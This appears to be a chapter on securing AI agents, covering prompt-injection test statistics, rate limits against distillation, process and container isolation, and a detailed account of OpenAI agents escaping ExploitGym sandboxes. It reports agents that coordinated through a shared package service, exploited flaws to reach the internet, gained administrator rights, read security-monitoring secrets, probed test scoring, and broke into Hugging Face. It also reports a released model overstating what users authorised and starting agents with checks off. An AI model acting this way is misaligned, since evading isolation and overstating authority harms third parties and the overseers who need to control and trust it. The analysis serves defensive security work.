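Some newer models have withstood every attempt in a test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where an automated check reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and tried each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, then among Anthropic's latest models.

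Zero successes in 720 attempts are consistent with a small but nonzero success rate. A common upper limit is the rate p at which 720 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. If all the attempts were independent, p satisfies (1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 167 tries.

But an evaluator may learn little more from ten tries of one scenario than from one try. In the extreme case, where a scenario either always works or never does, the test contains only 72 independent observations. The upper limit then rises to about 4%, and it now refers to the share of similar scenarios that might succeed. If 4% did succeed, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating a failed scenario but would have an even chance of success after trying 17 different ones. The true limit probably lies between 0.4% and 4%,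 but it could be higher if many of the 72 scenarios share the same trick.

Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the results show how well the newer models resist attacks developed for a predecessor. They are much weaker evidence of how well those models would resist an attacker who studies them and adjusts.

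It is also hard to tell how much the automated check contributed to the result. With permission checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, so the models themselves evidently resisted nearly all of these attacks. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. A test of that size would produce no successes about one time in seven even if the check contributed nothing.

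OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the same evaluation. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time when an automated reviewer checked the agent's actions and 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access. A competitor paid for the comparison, which also has other limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out safeguards that both companies build into theirs, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

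Even a much larger test could not support the kind of guarantee cryptography offers. For small p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is approximately np. An operator who wants less than a 1% chance of any success in 10,000 attempts therefore needs p to be below one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million independent attempts with no successes, and the result would still cover only the kinds of attack the testers had thought of.

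### Agents that keep trying

An agent can make repeated attempts even when no attacker is involved. It runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else, and this persistence is much of what makes agents useful. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, agents at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Many of these agents had been working on tasks they probably could not do.

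Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to build a working attack. In some tasks, the flaw may not be exploitable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls such tasks impossible and explains that the test's developers included them by accident, because it is not always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. According to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

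OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unsanctioned message board they had set up on a shared server. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard, since past failures do not prove that a task is impossible.

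A simple model helps explain why impossible tasks matter so much. Suppose an agent keeps trying until something passes the test's automatic scoring. Each try has a fixed chance u = 0.1% of passing in a way that breaks the rules, and a chance s of passing legitimately, which depends on the task. The share of successes that break the rules is then u / (s + u). The figures below are invented.

| Task | Legitimate success per try | Share of successes that break the rules |
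|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 1% | 9% |
| Impossible | 0% | 100% |

The agent is equally inclined to break the rules in all three rows. On an easy task, it usually finishes before it comes across a forbidden method. On an impossible task, only a rule-breaking success, a limit, or a decision to give up can end the loop, so retrying is in effect a search for ways to cheat. The chance of at least one rule-breaking success grows from 0.1% on the first try to about 10% after 100 tries and 63% after 1,000.

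OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board. Longer runs contain more tries, so they would have this effect even if the agents' behaviour never changed. But OpenAI also found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on, so the chance of breaking the rules on each try probably rose too.

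Training may have raised it further. In May 2026 OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on internet files the agent had no permission to reach. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to get internet access by attacking an internal server, but failed. Another agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had far more power over the machine than it needed, and used that power to change the time. Training rewarded it for completing the task.

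OpenAI's later review found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Probing was especially frequent when tools or internet access were missing or broken. An ordinary reliability problem, such as a broken tool, could therefore make a task impossible and teach the model to look for ways around restrictions. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

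The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. It ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness from OpenAI's coding product reduced the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. In the invented example above, a hundredfold reduction in the per-try chance of a rule-breaking success would lower the chance of at least one in 1,000 tries from 63% to 1%. Instructions do not always work this well. In METR's earlier experiment, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

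Released models occasionally behave in similar ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, during internal use, worked around safety or permission checks that had broken. Sometimes it did so by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses, which could still mean almost 100 in every million.

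Operators can make such searches less likely by letting the agent report that a task is impossible and having the harness accept this as a valid result. The training reward has to treat it as valid too, or the model will learn to keep going. A harness can also respond differently to different failures. A dropped connection is a good reason to try again, while a refused action should prompt the agent to change its plan or ask a person. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent look for a safer route after a refusal, but returns to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

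## Rate limits and quotas

A retry limit caps one program's attempts at one task, while a rate limit caps all the requests a client makes in a given time. The server keeps a counter for each client, which it identifies by an account, a network address or an API key (a secret string that a customer's program sends with every request). Each request adds one to the counter, and once the counter reaches the limit, say 60 in a minute, the server refuses further requests until the minute ends and the counter resets. A quota works the same way over a longer period, such as a month, and may cap money or data instead of requests.

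If a service enforces a limit of 60 requests a minute with a counter that restarts every minute, a client can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. Many services therefore use a token bucket. The client holds up to b tokens, each request uses one, and the server adds r tokens a second. In any period of t seconds, the client can make at most b + rt requests. With b = 20 and r = 1, that is 80 in a minute and 3,620 in an hour.

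Engineers introduced rate limits mainly to prevent overload. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and has 500 clients that each send one a second. If a bug makes another client send 9,500 a second, the server can answer only a tenth of the requests it receives, and the other clients lose about 90% of theirs. A limit of 10 a second for each client cuts the total to 510, which the server can handle. Rate limits also protect customers from unexpected bills and help providers share scarce computing power fairly.

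Rate limits and quotas assume that each client has one counter. An adversary can get a second counter by opening another account when the first reaches its limit, which a program stuck in a loop doesn't do.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

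That averages about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month that would be about 22 a day. A programmer with a coding agent can easily exceed that in an hour, because the agent sends the model a new request after each step. An account with average use would therefore stay far below any limit that paying customers would tolerate.

The average hides large differences. MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek only about 150,000. Moonshot made 3.4 million using "hundreds" of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 per account. That minimum is only about 110 a day if the campaign lasted a month.

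The companies reached Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China, through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic said these networks had no single point of failure, and it compared DeepSeek's coordinated traffic to load balancing, which spreads work over many machines. Redundancy and load balancing are standard reliability techniques, and here they helped the adversary survive bans.

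Anthropic described a larger campaign in a letter reported by Reuters (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. The letter was dated 10 June and went to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee (The Standard, 2026).

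Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes more than 151 million exchanges in the campaign to Alibaba between May and July. That is about 1.6 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter, whose totals the report does not repeat. The campaign may have grown after early June, or Anthropic may have traced more of the traffic to Alibaba later. The report also describes campaigns by several other companies.

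| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June (letter) | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |

At Alibaba's peak, 860 exchanges a day was heavy use, but that averages only one every 100 seconds. A limit of 60 a minute would allow 100 times as many.

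Moonshot's requests were also hard to distinguish from normal use because, according to Anthropic, it was forwarding questions from customers who thought they were using its own model, Kimi, and showing them Claude's answers. It then kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which resellers had recorded. Buying transcripts doesn't require an account. Some proxy services also used stolen API keys, so their requests counted against the limits of the legitimate customers who owned the keys.

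An adversary with N accounts, each limited to L requests a day, can make at most N × L requests a day. Halving L restricts every honest customer, while the adversary can make up for it by doubling N. Using many false identities to get round a rule that applies to each identity is called a Sybil attack. Whether a per-account limit can withstand one depends largely on the price of an account.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a false account costs $5 to set up and makes 26 requests a day for 30 days before the provider bans it. That is 780 requests, so the setup cost adds about 0.6 cents to each. Cutting the limit to 13 requests a day raises this to 1.3 cents but makes the service useless to many honest customers. If the limit stays at 26, banning the account after three days raises it to 6.4 cents, and an identity check that makes each false account cost $200 raises it to about 26 cents.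 Each of these measures raises the cost per request more than the lower limit does, and neither restricts honest customers' use, although some may object to identity checks or lose their accounts by mistake.

Anthropic looked for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, even though any one of those prompts might look harmless. By September, it was trying to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, in effect counting by organisation instead of by account. Its systems can also require proof of identity when they detect signs of abuse. Banning accounts in bulk was not enough by itself, because when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

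DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February allegations when the trade publication TechInformed reported on them, and Alibaba, which was also accused, did not immediately reply to Reuters in June. China's Ministry of Commerce later responded to similar US accusations over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

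Anthropic's figures come from its own investigations, and it has an interest in the dispute because it sells the model and supports restricting exports of AI chips to China. It said industry partners had corroborated some of the February findings. The point about rate limits depends on how many accounts there were and how much each one did, so disagreement over who ran them hardly affects it.

### Limits on guessing

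Rate limits work much better against people who try to guess a password or code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for federal agencies set a general limit of 100 consecutive failed attempts on each authenticator on an account, meaning each password, code generator or other means of proving identity. When someone reaches the limit, the system must disable that authenticator until its owner registers it again.

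NIST explains its limit of 100 guesses with the example of a six-digit code. There are a million possible codes, so 100 different guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a randomly chosen code. Without a limit, an attacker who made ten guesses a second could try every code in about 28 hours. Agencies may choose a lower limit, which would reduce the risk further but lock out more people who had mistyped their codes.

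An attacker gains nothing here by using 20,000 computers or false identities, because every wrong guess counts against the account under attack. The system must also keep the attacker from resetting that count. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* therefore states that sending the user a new code must not reset it, since each new code would otherwise allow another hundred guesses.

A PIN that unlocks a security device has a stricter limit of ten consecutive failures. NIST allows these PINs to be as short as four digits, so ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random one. The device often counts the failures itself, so a thief who steals it also has the counter. At the highest of NIST's three assurance levels, the device must check the PIN inside protected hardware.

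These odds apply only to random codes. People who choose their own often pick something like 123456, which an attacker would try first. NIST requires systems to reject common passwords and recommends a blocklist long enough to cover those an attacker would probably guess before reaching the limit. A much longer list adds little, because the limit stops the attacker from trying the extra entries.

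Biometric checks, such as fingerprint readers, can be much more likely to accept someone who is trying to deceive them than someone who isn't. NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better, measured with impostors who make no effort to imitate the owner. It warns that this rate doesn't account for active impersonation. It recommends that systems accept fewer than 7% of deliberate fakes in testing. A fake that worked 7% of the time would be 700 times as likely to succeed as an honest stranger, and if each try were independent, at least one of ten tries would succeed about half the time. Partly for this reason, NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device that the owner must have.

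NIST's limit would protect an AI product less than it protects a login system. An attacker who gets a hundred guesses at a random six-digit code has a 0.01% chance of success, compared with 63% for an attacker who gets a hundred tries at prompt injection in the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier.

Guess limits have two other weaknesses. They apply to each account separately, so an attacker who doesn't care which account they get into can spread guesses over many. At a one in 10,000 chance per account, an attacker who targets a million accounts protected only by six-digit codes would get into about 100. An attacker can also lock an owner out by failing on purpose. NIST suggests several ways to make such lockouts less likely, including tests to detect automated programs and delays that grow from 30 seconds to as much as an hour as failures accumulate.

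### Limits on outbound traffic

Anthropic uses another kind of rate limit to protect its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems where the weights are stored.

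These limits rely on the weights' large size. A file of S bits takes at least S/R seconds to cross a connection that carries R bits a second. The table uses an illustrative size of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, rather than the size of any particular model.

| Outbound limit | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

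A security team may not be able to react within 13 minutes, but over 93 days it has many chances to notice and block the transfer. Anthropic expected its limits to eventually become low enough to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its systems. This aim is stronger than that of most safeguards because it assumes that other defences have already failed. Anthropic also found that introducing the limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect intrusions.

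The calculation holds only if the limit applies to all servers combined. If each of 10,000 servers could send one megabit a second, an attacker who controlled all of them could send one ten-thousandth of the weights from each and finish in about 13 minutes. The limit also has to be enforced where the attacker can't change it, for instance in separate network equipment. It does not cover data that leaves by another route, such as a stolen disk. Anthropic considered physical attacks separately and, as another safeguard, required a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. The calculation should use the size of the smallest copy a thief would find useful, which may be smaller than the original.

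Legitimate traffic is a harder problem because an AI company has to send answers to its customers. If a service sends a billion answers a day, each about 1,000 bytes long, it sends a terabyte a day, or about 93 megabits a second. A lower limit would cut customers off, but at this limit an attacker who took over the whole connection could copy out a terabyte of weights in about a day.

Taking over the whole connection would stop every answer to customers for a day, and staff would soon notice. An attacker who used only 1% of the connection to avoid notice would need about 100 days, and one who used 10% would need about ten. Protection therefore depends on both the limit and how much unusual traffic can pass before somebody notices. Spare capacity weakens that protection, because a limit set for the busiest hour leaves plenty of room at night. A token bucket can help by allowing short bursts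 while keeping the day's total close to what customers normally use.

Anthropic called these limits experimental in 2025 and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Its security standard at the time was not meant to stop the most capable attackers, such as states that targeted the company specifically.

A cap on outbound traffic would not have prevented the distillation campaigns. If each exchange contained five kilobytes of text, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February would total 80 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the illustrative terabyte. The answers also left Anthropic's systems as ordinary responses to customers, which the cap has to allow. The cap protects the model's weights, but distillation can copy some of the model's capabilities without access to them.

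### Choosing what to count

The three kinds of limit use much the same arithmetic but differ in what they count and in how easily an adversary can avoid being counted.

| Limit | What it counts | How an adversary could avoid the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per account | One customer's use | Open or steal more accounts |
| Failed guesses | Wrong guesses at one secret | Attack a different account |
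| Outbound traffic | All data leaving a secure system | Find a route that does not cross the limit |

An adversary can avoid the limit on requests with a cheap false account. But someone who wants a particular person's password can't avoid the limit on guesses by attacking somebody else, and a thief who wants the model weights has to move them out of where they are stored. In both cases, the counter is attached to the thing that needs protection, at a point that any attempt to reach or remove it must pass, so the number of identities an adversary controls makes little difference.

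Operators of AI agents face the same choice, because an agent may be able to start other agents. Suppose each agent has a budget of $10 and may start five more, each with its own $10 budget. After three generations there are 156 agents, which can spend a total of $1,560. If the harness instead charges every agent's spending to the original job's budget, the total limit stays at $10 however many agents there are.

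A rate limit is also most useful against harm that builds up gradually. If a bank limits an agent's payment card to $200 a day and someone reviews the payments weekly, a diverted agent can spend at most $1,400 on the card before the review. A limit of 100 emails an hour gives no comparable protection if the first email can contain the whole customer database.

Overload limits and guess limits should also behave differently when the counter breaks. Operators often let an overload limit fail open, because refusing every customer would turn a faulty counter into an outage. If a guess limit fails open, an attacker can make unlimited guesses while the fault lasts. It therefore has to fail closed, even though nobody can log in until someone repairs the counter.

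## Process, container and virtual machine isolation

Isolation restricts which resources a program can reach, while a rate limit caps how much of them it can use. Operators commonly isolate code in a separate process, a container or a virtual machine, or run it in a language that lacks dangerous operations. All four methods keep an accident in one program from damaging others, but each leaves something shared that an adversary can attack.

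| Level | What it keeps apart | What usually stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Memory | Kernel, files, user account, network |
| Container | Memory, files, process lists, network settings | Kernel |
| Virtual machine | All of these and the kernel | Physical machine and the software that divides it |
| Language-level sandbox | Anything the language has no operation for | Interpreter and any functions the operator adds |

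### Processes

The processor and the kernel check every attempt by a process to use memory, so a program that writes to the wrong address crashes without corrupting other processes. Suppose a server handles 100 tasks at once and each has a 1% chance of crashing. If they all run in one process, any crash ends all of them, and the chance that they all finish is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If each runs in its own process, the server loses only one task on average.

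The same check stops a hostile program from reading another's memory, and Microsoft counts the separation between processes as a security boundary. But processes that run under one user account can normally open the same files, so a hostile program that can't access another's memory may still be able to edit its settings. This was part of the problem with User Account Control. Likewise, HumanEval's separate process didn't protect files that both processes could write to.

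### Containers

A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows only part of the machine. On Linux, a feature called namespaces gives the group its own file tree, list of running programs and network settings. A program inside normally cannot even name a file that belongs to another container.

A second Linux feature, control groups, caps the processor time and memory that a container can use. Engineers built such controls largely to keep workloads on one machine from starving each other. If 16 containers share 64 gigabytes of memory with a cap of 4 gigabytes each, a container with a memory leak can use no more than its 4 gigabytes, and the other 15 keep running.

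These caps do little to stop code written to escape a container, because an attack on the kernel may need only a few kilobytes of memory and a fraction of a second. All containers on a machine share one kernel, which has full control of the hardware, so a single kernel flaw that a program can trigger from inside one container may expose all the others. This is why Microsoft does not treat its standard Windows containers as a security boundary. Operators can lower the risk by blocking kernel requests that a container doesn't need, or by putting an emulated kernel between the container and the real one, as gVisor does.

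Packing more containers onto a machine saves money but increases this exposure. If one run in 1,000 tries to break out (an invented figure), a machine with 100 containers has a 9.5% chance of hosting at least one such run. A successful escape puts the other 99 containers at risk.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. Code that takes over the kernel of its virtual machine controls only that virtual machine, and must exploit another flaw, usually in the hypervisor, to reach the others. A hypervisor also tends to offer fewer operations than a full kernel, which leaves less to attack. But each virtual machine uses more memory than a container and usually starts more slowly.

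Cloud companies rely on virtual machines to separate customers who have no reason to trust each other, and Microsoft lists this separation among its security boundaries. The separation is imperfect because virtual machines still share processors and memory chips, and researchers have shown that a program can sometimes infer another virtual machine's data from small differences in timing. Operators often run containers inside a virtual machine so that code that escapes its container is still confined.

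Process, container and virtual machine isolation does not restrict what a program does over the connections it is allowed to have. If a virtual machine can reach an email server, the code inside can send email, however good the hypervisor is.

### Language-level sandboxes

A language-level sandbox is an interpreter, a program that reads and runs other programs, whose makers left out the operations that could do damage. The software company Pydantic designed Monty, a Python interpreter of this kind, to run code that a language model wrote and nobody has reviewed. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, code in Monty cannot by default read a file, open a network connection or start another program, because the interpreter has no operations for doing so. It can read the clock and obtain random numbers, though operators can disable both. Operators add any other access the code needs, whereas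 HumanEval's guard started with ordinary Python and removed dangerous commands.

Monty's developers make an explicit security promise that sandboxed code can reach only what the operator supplies, and they pay people who report ways out of the sandbox. The promise does not cover the safety of what the operator supplies. For example, an operator might add a function that fetches a web page. The function runs outside the sandbox with the operator's full permissions, so if it accepts any address, the sandboxed code has open access to the internet even though the sandbox is working correctly.

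Monty also shows that crash isolation and security isolation are different. It normally runs each session in a separate worker process, so a crash ends the worker but not the program that started it. Developers who use Rust can instead run the interpreter inside their own program. The restrictions on the code still apply, but a crash ends the whole program.

The separate process also helps against an adversary if the interpreter has a flaw. Pydantic starts each worker without the host's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and checks every message from a worker as if a hostile program had sent it. But for efficiency, Monty reuses each worker for 1,000 sessions by default. A hostile session that took over a worker at a random point in those 1,000 could observe about 500 later sessions on average. Pydantic advises operators whose users don't trust each other to replace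 the worker after every session.

These promises apply only to Monty itself. Monty can also send code to a remote worker. If that worker is ordinary, unrestricted Python, the only protection is whatever container or virtual machine surrounds it.

### One package service for many agents

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the ExploitGym test in July 2026, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled network access separately. Some runs had no internet access, and others could read web pages through a controlled cache.

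Many agents also had to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that other programs build on. Programmers usually download these from public sites. To avoid giving every container an outside connection, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. The first time someone requests a package, Artifactory downloads it from the internet and keeps a copy for later requests.

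Such a service improves reliability. If 10,000 runs each downloaded the same 50 packages from public sites, they would make 500,000 downloads, and some would fail. With a package service, 50 downloads are enough, and the runs can continue when a public site is down. JFrog advertises faster and more stable builds and continued access to stored packages during outages. Google Cloud says its equivalent makes access faster and more reliable. OpenAI says it wanted the service to let agents install packages while reducing direct outside access and "improving operational reliability".

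But the service also connected things OpenAI wanted to keep apart. Agents in different containers could all reach it, and it could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the service had internet access only so that it could download packages. An agent without internet access therefore stayed offline only as long as the service fetched nothing but packages for it.

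Many of the runs logged in to the service with the same credential, which made it harder to tell their requests apart or to cut off one agent without cutting off the others. According to METR, which investigated the incident with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the service does not isolate its users' activity. Agents could tell that other agents were running at the same time because they could see them installing packages.

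### From a message board to the internet

Agents had been writing files of their own to the service since at least 20 April. On 8 May, the agent with the impossible spreadsheet task left one there during its failed attack on the service. On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the service asking for it. By 13 May, other agents had begun to find such notes and add their own.

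OpenAI says the agents did this with the credential it had given them for installing packages and without exploiting any vulnerability. The containers were still isolated from each other, and the agents communicated by writing to a place that all of them could read.

Reaching the internet did take a vulnerability. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the service to make it send requests to outside addresses of their choice, relying partly on information from the message board. The same day, agents in an unrelated experiment reached the internet through the controlled web cache. They found six Hugging Face access keys that people had accidentally made public, and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform through which they could reach other sites. As in the first episode, the agents turned a permitted connection into a much broader one. OpenAI found no evidence that the second episode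 contributed to the July attack.

In late June, agents used the shared credential and another flaw to gain administrator rights over the package service. On 4 July, they used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI had installed it partly so that runs would not depend on unreliable public sites, but every run that installed packages now depended on a single internal service that agents could overload.

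OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. It also removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw, and by that evening they had a new message board.

Removing the shared credential had not stopped agents from leaving messages, because they could do so with only the permissions needed to install packages. Giving each agent its own credential would have made it easier to trace messages and shut out individual agents, but it would not have stopped the messages as long as agents could write something that other agents could read. METR reports that the agents found several other ways to communicate through the same service, although most messages went through the main board.

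### About 1,200 agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, although these agents were meant to be isolated from one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so they relied on AI models to read most of the material. They warn that these models made errors, some of which probably remain. The data seem nearly complete, since the investigators could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts.

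Isolation is supposed to prevent communication between agents, so that one agent's discovery can't help the rest. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If they are isolated, one agent escapes on average. If they can share what they find, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a way out, and then all 1,000 can use it. The average number of escapes rises from one to about 630, with no change in the agents' capabilities or the containers' strength.

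Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal files. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Among agents that had already been on the board for some hours, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

The board also undermined the budget OpenAI had set for each agent, because work could continue after the agent that began it had stopped. The agent that started the board was running low on its budget when another agent appeared with the same task and far more budget left. The first agent sent its notes and research to the second, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest.

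METR roughly classified 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak and found that about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many already had a way to produce the answer their task required, but they expected the scoring software to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so these agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the answer they had.

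Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live platform, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level control across several clusters of machines.

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, since the models pursued aims it had not intended. It points to the impossible tasks and faulty training described earlier, and to agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals. Isolation has to work even when training has failed in ways like these.

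### What failed and what held

On 9 July, two agents separately escaped their containers and gained full control of the virtual machine around them. One then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection because they ran outside the virtual machine, where the agent could not change them. The agent reached the internet through the package service instead.

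An agent with complete control of its own virtual machine still couldn't switch off the block on direct connections, so the block passes the question about enforcement, one of the four for judging a safeguard. It fails the question about whether every path goes through it. The path through the package service was open by design, so strengthening the block would not have helped.

The agents had more trouble with the programs they were supposed to attack in the test, which ran in separate containers. Many agents wanted to replace these targets with easier versions. They built modified targets and loaded them into the package service's store, but METR did not see them get one into use before its investigation period ended on 13 July. On 19 July, an agent that had gained control of much of the surrounding system took over the container that held its own target.

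On the same day, agents that could run commands inside the package service's container used a flaw in the Linux kernel to take control of the host machine. This is a typical weakness of containers, because they share the host's kernel. The flaw was recent but already public. Agents also used credentials from a compromised machine to read 956 stored secrets, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says that these actions played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

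The package service also carried material from one run to the next. In a separate test on 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the service's store, and used them to regain administrator rights. Starting each run in a fresh container would not have removed the key, because it was stored outside the containers.

A package store can also spread damage. Agents replaced a trusted container image, the template from which new containers start, with one of their own. Another run that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The service gives everyone the same stored copy to save time and survive outages, so one bad copy can reach everyone.

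The agents also passed through sandboxes at Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing. One of Modal's customers was running a public application for CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym. The agents took control of the customer's container and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had published an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. He said in the same statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, that Modal's own platform and isolation were not compromised.

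OpenAI and METR agree with Modal on this, although METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach. The incident is only modest evidence that Modal's isolation is strong, because the agents had little need to break out of the customer's container when they could already run code and reach the internet from inside it. It does show that a container can keep its contents away from other customers and still be used to attack someone on the internet.

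Some restrictions at Hugging Face also worked. One agent obtained a single worker's credential and tried to use it to explore the rest of the cluster, but Hugging Face's systems let the agent see only that worker and the machine the worker ran on. Other agents got much further with credentials that had broader permissions. At OpenAI, customer data and products were not affected, though agents trying to pass a test had little reason to target either.

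### A reliability mechanism or a flawed security control?

OpenAI's package service could be a reliability mechanism that people mistook for a security boundary, or a security control with flaws nobody had found. The difference affects what other operators should do, because patching fixes a flawed security control but does not turn a reliability mechanism into a security boundary.

The message board fits the first description well. Package services are designed to make software installation fast and dependable. METR understands that this one was not explicitly designed to separate its users' activity or stop them from communicating. In an ordinary company, the users are programmers who work together, so letting them see each other's packages does little harm. OpenAI placed the same service between agents that it wanted to isolate. Patching the service would not have stopped the agents from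 leaving messages, because they did not need to exploit a flaw.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) attributes the messaging to an upload credential "left behind", which agents turned into a shared memory. This suggests an oversight in one installation, but OpenAI says it gave agents the credential deliberately so that they could install packages, and the board returned after OpenAI had removed it. Although the credential made the messaging easier in May, the more basic problem was that the agents shared a place to write.

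The route to the internet looks more like a security control that failed. OpenAI says its network arrangements were meant to address risks including unauthorised outbound traffic and connections to prohibited destinations. Letting agents reach one internal service instead of the whole internet was a reasonable way to reduce exposure. OpenAI also says that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and that the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws.

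JFrog confirms that the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in self-hosted Artifactory, and it released fixes. Willison noted that the release notes for the fixed version credit eight vulnerabilities to OpenAI, though the agents did not necessarily use all eight in the attack. Even a product built and maintained as a security boundary can have flaws like these. The whole chain of events took 3 million GPU-hours, according to JFrog, or more than 340 years on a single GPU, and few human attackers could search on that scale.

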